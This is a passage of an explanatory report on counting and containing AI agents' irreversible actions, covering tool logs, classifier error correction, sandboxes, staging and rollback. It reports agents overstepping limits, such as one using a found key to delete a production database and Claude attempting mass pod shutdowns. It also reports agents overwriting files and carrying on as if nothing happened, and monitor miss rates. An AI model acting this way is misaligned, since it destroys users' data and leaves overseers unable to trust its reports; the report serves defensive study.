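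Most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, such as computer systems administration. Across occupations, stakes explain only about 3% of the variation in the number of action tools. High-stakes occupations in finance have many more tools than the overall pattern would predict.

An occupation's score can overstate what a tool does. The medical tools in the collection, for example, help process images but do not authorise prescriptions. The score is also not directly tied to reversibility. A tool that renames a file and one that wipes a disk would both get the medium score assigned to systems administrators. Stein suggests that future work could separate actions by how reversible they are.

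### How 65% and 0.8% fit together

Although 65% of tool use involves actions, only 0.8% of calls are irreversible, because most actions are easy to undo. Suppose the shop's developer saves a copy of the website's code and asks an agent to repair the checkout page. The agent makes 100 tool calls: 35 read files, 64 edit code or run tests on the developer's computer, and one emails the customer who reported the fault. So 65% of the calls are actions, but only the email, 1% of the calls, is irreversible, because the developer can restore the saved code.

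*Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) divided coding agents' test runs into quarters and compared how often the agents read or searched with how often they wrote files or ran commands. With several of the models, the agents mostly read at first and switched to writing and running commands around the midpoint. By the final quarter, writes and commands often made up 70% to 90% of all calls. These figures overstate how often the agents changed anything, because the paper counts every terminal command as "execute/write", even one that only lists the files in a folder.

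File edits are not always harmless or restorable. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and files. Writing to files was the most common operation, at 44%. Agents replaced source code with placeholders, emptied files or overwrote real data with made-up data. Users can repair this damage if they have a recent copy.

Another 17% of the cases involved leaked secrets, which restoring a copy cannot undo. Of the reports that recorded the agent's reaction, 68% described it carrying on as if nothing had gone wrong. A user who trusts the agent may therefore discover a loss only after the last good backup has expired. Since the paper studied cases where something had gone wrong, these percentages don't measure how often ordinary file edits cause harm.

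The 0.8% and 65% figures are compatible, but they can't be combined into a rate, so dividing the first by the second doesn't show that about 1% of agents' actions are irreversible. The 0.8% is a share of calls made by agents running on Claude, including agents that use no MCP tools, while the 65% is a share of downloads of public MCP servers, whichever model the agents run on.

### Payments

Stein's work on payments was part of a trial in which the UK AI Security Institute and the Bank of England jointly monitored agent tools. Financial regulators want to know early if agents start moving large amounts of money, particularly in cryptocurrencies.

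A model graded each server by how much control over payments it gives an agent. At the lowest level, the agent can only look at invoices or past transactions. At the next, it can create a payment request for somebody else to complete. Above that, it can pay through a company such as Stripe or PayPal. At the highest level, it can pay directly, for example by sending cryptocurrency from a wallet. Human checkers agreed with the model's grades 83% of the time.

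The top two levels of this autonomy scale also differ in reversibility. A payer can dispute some payments made through a company, but not a direct cryptocurrency transfer. Stein found a trend towards tools for direct cryptocurrency payments, which suggests that some developers are choosing the hardest type of payment to reverse.

The number of servers that can execute payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, about a 34-fold increase. Over the same period, the number of public agent tools of all kinds grew about 36-fold, from roughly 4,900 to 177,000. The comparison is loose because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but it suggests that payment tools did not become a much larger share of all agent tools.

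Tool counts can alert regulators to a new kind of tool early, so they can ask companies about it sooner. A server for cryptocurrency wallets from the exchange Coinbase appeared on GitHub in January 2025, and an official version followed in April. Coinbase announced its agent wallet on its website only in the middle of the year. Stein notes that no such wallets had yet been found through interviews and surveys of regulated companies.

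The count of 1,578 servers does not show how many payments agents made through them. Stein proposes that financial authorities track agents' actions as a share of all transactions, which would require data on the payments themselves. Anthropic's sample comes closer to such data because it records calls, but the company cannot confirm the cryptocurrency trades in it. Neither study gives the number or value of payments that agents made.

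### Messages

There is even less evidence on messages. The main text of Anthropic's study gives no total for them. Stein's data show that tools for sending messages are popular. Among high-stakes action servers with users around the world, the most downloaded connects agents to Google Workspace, where they can send emails and manage access permissions, but people may install it just to let an agent read their calendar.

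Some users let an agent read freely but keep control of what it sends. Anthropic gives the example of a person who always allows Claude to read their calendar but requires approval before it sends an invitation. In a log of tool calls, an invitation the person approved might look the same as one the agent sent without approval.

Agents can also send messages with tools meant for something else. An agent with a browser can open a webmail page and click "send". In a response to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Anthropic (2026) describes an agent without email access that relays a message by editing a calendar invitation's description. A count of calls to email tools would miss both messages.

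### How old the 0.8% is

Anthropic published its figure on 18 February 2026, so by December 2026 the calls behind it were roughly a year old. Agents spread quickly in the meantime. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February 2026. Anthropic later studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and reported that the share of GitHub projects with signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

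This growth could have pushed the irreversible share in either direction. More coding would tend to lower it, because coding agents make many edits that can be undone, while more customer service or sales work would tend to raise it, because those agents write to people outside the company. The number of irreversible actions could rise even if the share fell. If agents made twice as many calls and the share dropped from 0.8% to 0.6%, they would take 50% more irreversible actions.

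Anthropic's later *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of how well the company can oversee and intervene in what agents do on its own systems. The 0.8% describes its customers' agents instead, so the two measurements can't be used together to show change over time.

Figures from other providers would help show whether 0.8% is typical, and Anthropic has called on other developers to publish evidence about how people use their agents. Comparisons would also need common definitions. In its response to NIST, Anthropic argues that researchers lack shared terms for cases where an agent works normally, stays within its permissions and still does harm. In one example, a user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and those from a certain person. The user means only the emails that person sent last month, but the agent deletes everything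 in both groups. One provider might record this as a harmful deletion and another as a task completed as instructed.

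## How can irreversible actions be counted from logs?

An organisation can count its agents' irreversible actions by logging every tool call, classifying each one by how easily it can be undone, revising the class if the action turns out to be easier or harder to undo than it first seemed, and adding up the calls classed as irreversible. No agreed procedure exists, but researchers and companies have built most of the pieces for the related purpose of deciding what an agent may do without asking.

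### From log entries to a count

Each log entry needs the tool's name, its arguments (the details the agent passes to it, such as a recipient and a message), the target system, the authority for the call and the result. The target matters because the same command could delete a test database or the live one. The authority shows whether a person approved the call or the agent acted under a standing permission.

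An MCP call contains the tool's name and arguments, and the result has an error flag, according to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026). The organisation has to add whether a person approved the call and whether the target was live. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) argue in *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents that keep information between sessions, that an agent's commitments to outsiders must remain traceable to whatever authorised them. The log should also allow "unknown" as a result, because money may have moved even if a payment request times out.

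Suppose the shop's agent makes these five successful calls in one day, and the shop reviews them 60 days later:

| Call | Target | Authority | Class that day | Class after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read order 5512 | Live order database | Standing permission | No effect | No effect |
| Refund £40 | Card processor | Standing permission up to £50 | Compensable | Compensable |
| Email the customer | Customer's mailbox | Staff member approved | Irreversible | Irreversible |
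| Delete an old supplier contract | Shared drive, 30 days of backups | Standing permission | Restorable | Irreversible |
| Delete a customer's photo of a kettle | Shared drive, no known backup | Standing permission | Irreversible | Restorable |

The contract moved up a class when the last backup containing it expired. The photo moved down because somebody found the original attachment in the shop's mailbox and restored it. The count is two on both dates, but the set of actions counted changed.

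Because backups keep expiring, a month's count tends to grow the longer the shop waits to count. To compare January and June fairly, the shop should use the same delay for both. Payments may need a longer delay than files. In the US, a credit card issuer has up to 90 days to resolve a qualifying billing dispute, according to the company TinyFish's newsletter.

If a call counts as restorable only because of a backup, the log should also identify the backup. Waghmare and Sufi require the deployment to confirm that it has saved the earlier state before the call runs. Without that confirmation, the call keeps the class it would have without a backup.

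Ordinary logs often lack these details. OpenTelemetry is a widely used open standard for recording what software does. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording a tool's name but makes arguments and results opt-in because they may contain sensitive information. A default log may therefore show that an agent called "delete file" without showing which file, so anyone counting irreversible actions from it must rely mostly on the tool's name.

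### Labels on tools

The cheapest method is to label each tool once and give every call to it the same class. An MCP server can attach four yes-or-no hints to a tool:

| Hint | Meaning of "yes" | Assumed if missing |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not change its environment | No |
| Destructive | It may delete or overwrite things, not only add them | Yes |
| Idempotent | Repeating the same call has no further effect | No |
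| Open-world | It interacts with outside people or systems | Yes |

None of the four labels indicates whether anyone can undo the action. Sending an email only adds a message, so the label "not destructive" can be accurate for an email tool. Deleting a file from a drive with nightly backups is destructive, but the file can be restored.

The MCP specification requires client programs, which connect agents to servers, to treat hints as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A server could label a tool read-only even if the tool deletes the user's files (Model Context Protocol blog, 2026). A more common problem is that many servers provide no hints, so the cautious defaults classify even a calculator as a destructive tool that reaches the outside world.

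Waghmare and Sufi compared the hints with their own registry, which assigns draft classes to 536 tools from 20 MCP servers. The registry classes 62.1% of the tools as no-effect, 5.8% as restorable, 3.4% as compensable, 7.3% as hard to recover and 21.5% as irreversible. The irreversible share is far above Anthropic's 0.8% because the registry counts each tool once, however often agents call it. Anyone who uses these classes must also decide whether to count "hard to recover" tools as irreversible, which would raise the irreversible share from 21.5% to 28.7%.

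To make the comparison, they translated each tool's hints into a class. They classed read-only tools as "no effect" and any other tool that reaches outsiders as "irreversible". The remaining tools were "hard to recover" if destructive and "restorable" if not. No combination of hints produces "compensable".

The two sets of labels differed for 118 of the 481 tools with comparable hints, or about a quarter. The hints gave the higher class, meaning harder to undo, for 85 of those 118 tools and the lower class for 33.

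The gap is wider for the irreversible class alone. The hints label 154 of the 481 tools as irreversible and the registry labels 98, with only 73 tools in common. Ten of the tools labeled irreversible in the registry carry a read-only hint, so a count based on hints would treat every call to them as harmless. Because the registry is a draft, these differences show how much the total depends on the labels, but they don't measure how often the hints are wrong.

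Hints might be more useful if they came with the result of a call as well as with the tool. A mail server could then report, for example, that the sender can still recall a particular message. A group that includes Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic staff is discussing this change for MCP.

### Rules that read the arguments

A database tool may look up a price in one call and erase the price list in the next, so a label on the tool has to cover both. Waghmare and Sufi first give each tool the class of its broadest effect, then use rules to lower the class when a call's arguments match a narrower, safer form. For instance, a call to a file-editing tool that only previews the edit has no effect.

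Such rules are easy to get wrong. A database command that begins with SELECT normally only reads data, but it can also call a function that changes data. Waghmare and Sufi therefore advise writing rules that recognise a specific safe form, rather than rules that only check that dangerous words are absent. Their software gave the expected class in all 738 of their checks, but the expected answers came from the same rules, so the checks tested whether the software follows the rules, not whether the rules are right.

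Rules can also take the current situation into account. Kang and colleagues have a person write down, for each tool, which actions reverse it and under what conditions. Before each check, their program works out the current state from the database and the calls already made, instead of relying on the agent's own estimate. A rule of this kind could class a change of delivery address in the shop's log as restorable until the courier collects the parcel.

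Rules give the same answer every time, which helps when comparing one year with the next. But somebody has to write them for every tool and update them when the tool changes. They also work poorly for tools that run code, because no simple pattern can show what a 200-line script will do.

### Letting a language model judge

A language model can read the script and the conversation that led to it. Anthropic used this method for its 0.8% estimate, with Claude as the judge.

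Anthropic has since published evidence on how well a model can judge tool calls, though for a different purpose. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a model reviews each call and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

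The model's advantage comes partly from context. When a command could discard unsaved code changes, auto mode receives the project's current state before the command runs, so it can check what the user would lose.

The 89% does not apply directly to a count of irreversible actions, because the commands in the test were clearly dangerous, while most of the calls to be sorted for a count are routine. Auto mode also has a different purpose from a count. If a user asks an agent to email a customer, auto mode should allow the email, but the count should include it.

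A model that labels logged actions also needs a category for those that can't be undone. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) studied an agent that takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. A model scored the agent's conversations for intent, brand voice and personalisation. In 114 conversations the model's notes described a fault in the order confirmation or the basket, and in 113 of these it marked the fault under "brand voice", because the form had no better category. The automatic check that decided whether a conversation had failed ignored these scores. It flagged none of 100 conversations in which human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. Similarly, a model that can only rate calls as "risky" or "safe" could detect that an email can't be recalled, yet the email would not be counted as irreversible.

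Classifying the same action several times can expose unclear definitions. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, runs its own approval model several times on the same test case. When the results are split, such as six approvals and four blocks, the company has usually found that its policy or prompt was too vague. Cursor also handles most actions with fixed rules and sandboxing, and uses the model mainly for the rest. Researchers counting irreversible actions could likewise use rules for clear cases and a model for scripts and unfamiliar tools.

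### Why small error rates matter

Because irreversible actions are rare, anyone who counts them with a classifier needs to correct for its errors. Two error measures matter here. Sensitivity is the share of irreversible calls that the classifier correctly flags. The false-positive rate is the share of all other calls that it wrongly flags. If both are known, a standard correction called the Rogan–Gladen estimator gives the true share:

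true share = (observed share − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* derives this from the fact that the observed share is a mixture of correct flags and false alarms. — 

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies the same correction to language models used as judges and estimates their error rates from human-labelled examples.

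Suppose a classifier flags 0.8% of calls and has a sensitivity of 90%. These error rates are illustrative, not measurements of Anthropic's classifier:

| False-positive rate | Corrected irreversible share |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.89% |
| 0.1% | 0.78% |
| 0.4% | 0.45% |
| 0.8% | 0% |

At a false-positive rate of 0.4%, the true share is about half the observed one. In a million calls, about 4,460 would be irreversible, and the classifier would flag about 4,020 of them. It would also wrongly flag 0.4% of the other 995,540 calls, or about 3,980, bringing the total to 8,000. At a false-positive rate of 0.8%, the classifier could flag 8,000 calls even if none were irreversible.

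Sensitivity affects the corrected share much less than the false-positive rate does. With the false-positive rate fixed at 0.4%, raising sensitivity from 80% to 100% only lowers the corrected share from 0.50% to 0.40%.

Auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real calls in Anthropic's tests, according to a summary by gu-log (2026). In the same tests, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted.

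Measuring such a low rate takes a lot of labelling. If people label 1,000 reversible calls and the classifier wrongly flags four, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be from 0.1% to 1%, so there may have been no irreversible actions. If it wrongly flags 40 of 10,000, the corrected share of irreversible actions would be between roughly 0.3% and 0.6%, before allowing for uncertainty about sensitivity.

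In the example, checking a sample of a few hundred flagged calls by hand would be enough to show that about half are false alarms. Missed cases are much harder to find, since only about one in 2,200 unflagged calls would be irreversible.

The correction gives a negative result if the observed share is below the false-positive rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) sets such results to zero. The correction also becomes unstable when sensitivity is only slightly higher than the false-positive rate, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes. It doesn't work at all for a check that never flags anything, like the one on the coffee agent.

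The correction also assumes that error rates are the same for all calls. A classifier tested on coding agents may make more mistakes on customer service agents, so a shift from one kind of work to the other could look like a change in the irreversible share.

### When calls and effects don't match

Even a perfect classifier would miscount irreversible actions if it classified each tool call separately. Suppose the shop's agent writes a script that emails 1,000 customers and runs it with a single tool call. The classifier would count one irreversible action, although the shop has sent 1,000 emails it cannot take back. The count would have been 1,000 if the agent had called the email tool once per customer.

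During a long session at Anthropic, Claude tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (small groups of running programs) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs in progress on hundreds of processors. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran. A log should record such attempts separately from completed actions, because they had no effect but show what the agent would have done.

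The target system often has a better record of the effects than the agent's log. The shop's mail server logs each message it sends, whether the agent used an email tool, a script or a browser. Comparing the server's log with the agent's would reveal the 999 missing emails.

Several steps that can each be undone can also add up to an irreversible action. A deleted file can be restored while a backup exists, and a deleted backup can be replaced while the file exists, but an agent that deletes both has destroyed the contents permanently. Labeling each tool as reversible or irreversible would miss this, and so could checking both steps against the state of the system before the first deletion. Anyone counting from logs has to track which copies remain after every call.

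Leaks are another example. An agent that has read a customer's record could include the customer's details in a web address it opens, which would disclose them to whoever runs the site. Reading the record changes nothing by itself, and opening a web page usually doesn't either, so Waghmare and Sufi's software tracks the session. Once an agent has read data, the software treats any call that could send data out as irreversible unless every destination is on an approved list.

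They tested the session rule on recorded runs in which attackers had tried to hijack an agent. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. The session rule would have paused the agent at that action in all 29, while a simpler rule based on whether a call reads or writes would have done so in 18. The session rule caught the other 11 only because it treats a visit to a web page as a possible leak. That caution suits a security check better than a count, since most page visits disclose nothing sensitive.

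### Dividing and weighting the count

A raw count of irreversible actions grows with the business, so comparisons need a denominator. Suppose the shop has 5,000 customers, and in one month its agent handles 1,000 complaints and sends 1,000 emails, using 4,000 tool calls and ten hours of running time.

| Irreversible actions per | Result | What can change it, even if the shop relies on the agent no more than before |
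|---|---|---|
| Tool call | 0.25 | Reading more records before each reply lowers it |
| Task | 1 | Splitting each complaint into two tasks halves it |
| Agent-hour | 100 | A model that works twice as fast doubles it |
| Customer | 0.2 | A faulty batch of kettles raises it |

Reporting a count per run or per call can change the impression it gives. In 1,209 recorded runs without attacks, Waghmare and Sufi's software would have asked for approval 1,904 times. That is about 1.6 requests per run or 22 per 100 calls, and the per-run figure makes the interruptions sound more frequent.

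Tasks are probably a better unit than calls for measuring integration depth, because managers hand over tasks. Counting tasks requires a record of which calls belong to each one. The current version of the Model Context Protocol (2026) no longer has built-in sessions, so the shop would need to attach its own complaint number to every call.

The shop could also divide the agent's emails to customers by all emails to customers, including those its staff write. This figure would show how much of the work had moved to the agent, and a busy month would not change it if emails from staff and the agent rose in the same proportion. Calculating it requires logs of what people do as well as what agents do.

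Weighting actions by value would stop a £5 refund from counting as much as a £20,000 order. This works reasonably well for payments, although one large order can outweigh a year of refunds. Emails and deleted files have no obvious price. A severity score could replace the price, but some scores already include reversibility. In its auto mode research, Anthropic used a scale from 0, for a fully reversible action on the user's own files, to 10, for irreversible harm to a whole company. Weighting irreversible actions by such a score would partly count reversibility twice. It is simpler to report payments, messages, deletions and production changes separately, with the total value for payments.

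### Who holds the logs

The information needed for a count is spread across several organisations. The model's provider sees tool calls from many customers but usually can't tell whether a customer has a backup. The organisation running the agent can see the calls, the approvals and its own backups. The bank or mail company sees the payment or message but may not know that an agent sent it.

The organisation running the agent is therefore best placed to count irreversible actions, provided it keeps suitable records. An earlier version of the MCP specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), recommends that client programs log tool use for audits. MCP servers can also send log messages to clients, but MCP's developers have proposed replacing this feature with OpenTelemetry or plain error output, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. A national figure would require many organisations to report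 totals based on the same classes.

Incident logs are not enough for counting irreversible actions, because they cover only what went wrong. Anthropic keeps an internal log of agents' misbehaviour, with cases such as deleting branches of shared code after misreading an instruction. A log like that would omit the shop's 1,000 emails if they all went out as intended.

### Rules on records and approval

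The *Agentic AI addendum to the AI technical standard for Australian Government* refers directly to irreversible actions. The Digital Transformation Agency (2026), which advises the Australian Government on technology, announced it on 4 June. The addendum gives best-practice guidance for government agencies, which are expected to apply it together with the main standard.

The Digital Transformation Agency's *Whole of AI lifecycle* requires agencies to maintain human oversight, and the measures it lists for this include "enabling human intervention processes for irreversible or high-risk actions" (criterion AGT.1.2). It also requires agencies to make a human accountable for agents' decisions, and suggests records that people can review and audit (AGT.1.1). Agencies should capture the information they need for record keeping, including prompts that agents create and the inputs and outputs of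 each workflow (AGT.2.1).

An agency that followed all three criteria would have much of the data for a count, although none of them requires one. The criteria also don't define "irreversible", so one agency could require approval for every email to a citizen while another let its agents send them without it, and both could believe they were following the standard.

The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, even a reversible one. The recommendation is not a law, and each developer decides how to implement it.

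A recorded approval doesn't prove that anyone considered the action. In Anthropic's study with paid testers, people rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. The shop's log could also record how long each approval took, because someone who approves a refund and three emails within two seconds probably hasn't read them.

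## How do sandboxes and staging hold effects back?

Sandboxes and staging can prevent many of an agent's mistakes from having outside effects. A sandbox limits which files, networks and systems the agent can reach. Staging holds the agent's changes in a separate layer until someone commits them (applies them to the real system). Undo logs and compensating actions, by contrast, repair effects after they happen.

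### The limits on Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs either in the cloud or on the user's computer. In the cloud it works inside a container, effectively a separate computer, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026). If the agent deletes every file in the container, the files on the user's computer are unaffected.

OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two phases of a cloud task. During setup, the container can go online to install the software the project needs, and it can use any passwords or keys the user has supplied. Before the agent starts work, the system removes those secrets and, by default, switches off the network. If a malicious instruction hidden in a file then takes over the agent, the agent has no access to those secrets and, under the default setting, no network connection for sending the user's code elsewhere.

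On the user's computer, Codex relies on the operating system to enforce its limits. macOS does this with a built-in feature called Seatbelt, and Linux and Windows have their own methods. The limits also apply to any program the agent starts, as OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains, so the agent cannot escape them by putting a forbidden command in a script.

| Default limit on a local machine | What it prevents | What the agent can still do |
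|---|---|---|
| Commands have no network access | Sending stolen data out, downloading malicious code | Read files and change the project |
| Commands can write only to the project folder and temporary folders | Damage to system files and other projects | Overwrite or delete the user's work in the project |
| The folder with the project's Git history is read-only | Erasing saved versions of the code | Destroy changes that the user has not yet saved to Git |

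These limits apply to commands, but Codex can also act through connectors, which link it to outside services. Codex always asks for approval if a connector's tool is labeled "destructive", and it can also ask about tools labeled as having other side effects. The rule for destructive tools can miss email tools, because sending a message doesn't destroy anything.

A user can also remove the sandbox, using a mode OpenAI calls "danger-full-access". If the user also turns off approval requests, Codex can run any command immediately. It can then do almost anything the user's own account can do, such as emptying a folder of family photos or using a stored password to change a live database. OpenAI's settings for its own use of Codex, published in *Running Codex safely*, allow only a read-only mode and the mode that limits writing to the workspace.

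People have practical reasons to loosen a sandbox. OpenAI launched the cloud version of Codex with no network access while the agent worked. Users asked for a choice, partly because an agent may discover mid-task that it needs a software package that isn't installed. They can now allow particular websites for each project. On a local machine, they can let a single command run outside the sandbox if it fails inside.

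*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that badly fitting sandboxes contributed to 41 of its 290 reports of agents misusing files. Some blocked ordinary work such as running tests, and repeated requests to rerun commands outside the sandbox led users to turn the protection off. Others did nothing to protect the files inside them.

A well-fitted sandbox means people have fewer questions to answer. Cursor uses an approval model to review the actions that sandboxing and fixed rules don't settle. In *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, Gomes and McPeak report that the model blocks about 4% of these actions, and that only about 7% of chats interrupt the user at least once.

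### Staging files with YoloFS

A sandbox has to let an agent change some files, or the agent would be of little use. YoloFS, the file system built for *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, protects those files by staging the changes. (Its name comes from "YOLO mode", slang for letting an agent run without approvals.)

Suppose the shop's agent updates the price list and deletes an old supplier contract. When the agent first opens the price list for writing, YoloFS copies the file to a separate store, and the agent edits the copy. For the contract, YoloFS only records that the file should appear missing. The agent now sees new prices and no contract, while the real disk still holds the old prices and the contract. The owner can review the differences and, unlike the agent, can commit or discard them.

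By default, YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files the command changed. If the agent notices damage, it can return to an earlier snapshot and try something else. YoloFS keeps a record of the abandoned changes, so the agent can restore them if returning was a mistake.

Staging doesn't help with reading, because nobody can undo the disclosure once an agent has read a password. YoloFS therefore lets the user block particular files or require approval before the agent opens them. If nobody answers a request for approval in time, YoloFS refuses access. It controls only files, so it can't hold back emails or payments.

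### Eleven commands with hidden damage

To test YoloFS, its developers built 11 small projects of 10 to 41 lines of code each and asked an agent, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, to run a routine command that also did hidden damage. In one project, a "lint" command, which should only check code for errors, deleted source files. The agent saw a list of changed files after each command, but nobody had told it to look for damage.

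In 8 of the 11 tasks, the agent recognised the damage and returned to an earlier snapshot. After the lint command, for example, it reasoned that deleting two files "seems unusual for a linting tool". Without YoloFS, the same agent let the damage happen in 10 tasks and asked the user before going ahead in the remaining one.

The agent accepted the damage in three tasks:

- **Deploy:** a script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. The agent noticed the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment.
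- **Install:** a setup script replaced the project's settings with standard ones for production. The agent judged them "safe and expected".
- **Config-fix:** a program reset two settings files. The agent read both and concluded that the changes were the fixes it had run the program to make.

The agent saw the changes each time but misjudged them because they resembled what the command was supposed to do. How easily the agent could inspect a command's code does not explain the difference. The deploy script was short and readable, but the agent had no source code for config-fix or for the lint program, whose damage it did catch.

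Since YoloFS had staged all the changes, a user could still have rejected them. The test had no human reviewers, so it can't show how many people would have spotted the damage the agent had accepted. Two missing files are also easier to notice in a tiny project than among hundreds of changes.

Newer models may do better. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions in browsing and workplace tests. But the YoloFS test mostly measured a different skill, recognising the damage a command has already done.

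Staging also meant fewer interruptions. On 112 routine file tasks, Claude Code needed the user 0.4 times per task with YoloFS and 0.9 times without it, and it succeeded about equally often (99% and 98%).

### Messages and money

The simplest way to hold back an agent's messages is to let it write only drafts. Jotform's *How to Review AI-Generated Email Drafts Before Sending Them* (2025) describes an agent that reads a Gmail inbox and drafts replies, which the user reviews and sends. Delayed sending, as with Gmail's "Undo" button, requires less work from the user because a message goes out unless somebody stops it.

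*Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) combines staged files with an outbox that holds messages and other outside effects until the system has checked the whole task. In the paper's example, an agent investigating a fault reads logs that contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message to colleagues. Each step looks normal by itself. The system records what each result was derived from, so it can detect that the message draws on a file containing a secret, even if the summary has changed the wording.

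Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows that would each have led to a harmful effect, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. Cordon stopped all 45 before the effect happened, while checks modelled on existing defences stopped 14. The researchers designed the workflows around the risks Cordon addresses, so it would probably catch a smaller share of the mistakes agents make in ordinary work.

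A shop can hold back a payment by using a dry run, in which a program works out what an action would do without doing it. Suppose the shop's agent is about to order 200 kettles at £25 each when the shop needs only 20. A dry run would show a total of £5,000 where the owner expected £500, and the owner could correct the order before paying.

A dry run matters more for actions that involve a payment than for many others, because undoing one may not refund the money. *NaSh* (Gyawali, Kallas and colleagues, 2025), a design for a command line that takes instructions in plain language, gives the example of cloud services that might let a customer undo an action but not the payment for it.

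### Data and production systems

Soft deletion hides data and erases it only after a waiting period. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, describes the incident at Railway, which hosted the database. The agent was working on an unrelated problem and decided a deletion would help. It found an access key on the user's computer and sent the deletion request directly to Railway's programming interface.

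Railway delayed database deletions made through its website by 48 hours so that users could cancel them, but it carried out API deletions immediately. After an AI agent deleted a company's database, Railway recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). Railway then extended the 48-hour delay to API deletions. It also delayed the deletion of backups, because the agent's request had made those look unavailable too.

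The delay helps only if somebody notices the loss within those two days. Replit introduced a longer, seven-day period for deleted databases, according to Palmer (2025).

Railway lets users stage changes to a production service's setup. A user or agent can add a service, change a setting or remove a database, but nothing takes effect until someone presses "deploy". Before that, the user can review all the changes and discard any that look wrong.

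Software teams do something similar when a person reviews a coding agent's proposed changes before merging them into the shared code. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) point out in *Guarded Commits* that the agent can merge without waiting for the review if its own process holds the credential for merging.

In Bindschaedler and colleagues' design, a separate program holds the credential. Just before merging, it checks that a reviewer has approved the exact version about to go in, so any later edit invalidates the approval. They tested the idea on 271,035 records from code review, translation and writing assistance. The test shows that the necessary records can be built, but not how well the design would work with live agents.

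### What waiting costs

Staging can postpone an outside effect, but it can't replace one that the work requires. If an agent drafts an apology email to a customer with a broken kettle, the draft is no use to the customer until a person or a program sends it.

Even changes inside a company have to leave staging before other people can use them. Gyawali and colleagues note that staged files stay hidden from other programs until the user commits them, and that with ordinary staging the user can't discard them afterward. The shop's staff keep quoting the old prices until the owner commits the staged price list, and then they quote the new prices, including any that are wrong.

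The facts can also change while an action waits. Suppose the agent prepares a £40 refund at noon, a staff member refunds the same customer at two, and the owner approves the agent's refund at three. The shop has now paid twice. A program could refuse to commit an action if anything about the order had changed, but then even a harmless note added to the order would block the refund.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) studies this trade-off. In one example, an agent plans to put a checked dataset into use. A routine audit update and a failed check would both change the dataset's version number, but only the failed check would make the plan unsafe. A guard based only on the version number would stop the agent in both cases.

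When actions are gathered at the commit, each approval also covers more of them. Gyawali and colleagues propose that a program delay its calls to outside services and continue with any work that doesn't depend on them. In one data analysis task, the user would get one approval request for four calls. With fewer requests, people may have more patience to read each one, but a hurried approval then releases four effects instead of one.

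### A hundred edits, one release

Staging can greatly reduce a count of irreversible actions without changing how much an organisation relies on its agents. Suppose the shop's agent makes 100 edits to the website. If it edits the live site, customers can see every version, and the shop may have to honour a wrong price from any of them, so someone could reasonably count 100 irreversible actions. If the agent stages the edits and then publishes them with one command, only the last of its 101 tool calls is irreversible. The irreversible share drops from 100% to about 1%.

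Part of this drop reflects a real reduction in risk. If the agent enters a wrong price in its 30th edit and corrects it in its 60th, no customer sees the mistake. But 100 emails released from an outbox with one command still reach 100 customers. A count of commits would record one irreversible action in each case, although staging prevented effects in the first and only bundled them in the second.

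Counting every file in a commit would cause the opposite problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that YoloFS wrote over 100,000 files to the real disk in one commit, during a performance test that included building the Linux kernel. Few of those files would matter to anyone outside the project, and a developer with a backup could restore the disk. It makes more sense to count each website release that customers saw and each message that left an outbox.

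The count also depends on who makes the commit. With YoloFS or Jotform's email agent, a person takes the last step, so a log of the agent's own calls might contain no irreversible actions at all. If staff read the drafts and change some of them, that zero correctly reflects that the shop has not yet let the agent act alone. If they send every draft unread, the agent in effect decides what customers receive, but the count leaves this out. To show the difference, the shop could record what each release contained, who or what prepared it, who released it, and whether anyone changed it first.

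## How do undo logs and rollback reverse effects?

An undo log, a technique database engineers developed decades ago, keeps a copy of whatever each change replaces, so an agent can change the real system immediately and still reverse the change. Rollback restores the earlier state exactly, as long as nobody else has acted on the change. Once a customer or a bank has acted on it, reversing it requires a compensating action, and part of the effect remains.

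### Transactions

A database transaction is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. Suppose the shop has 12 kettles in stock and a customer orders one. The software must lower the stock to 11 and add a kettle to the order. If the program crashed after lowering the stock but before updating the order, the database would show 11 kettles in stock and no kettle in the order. Putting both changes in one transaction prevents this.

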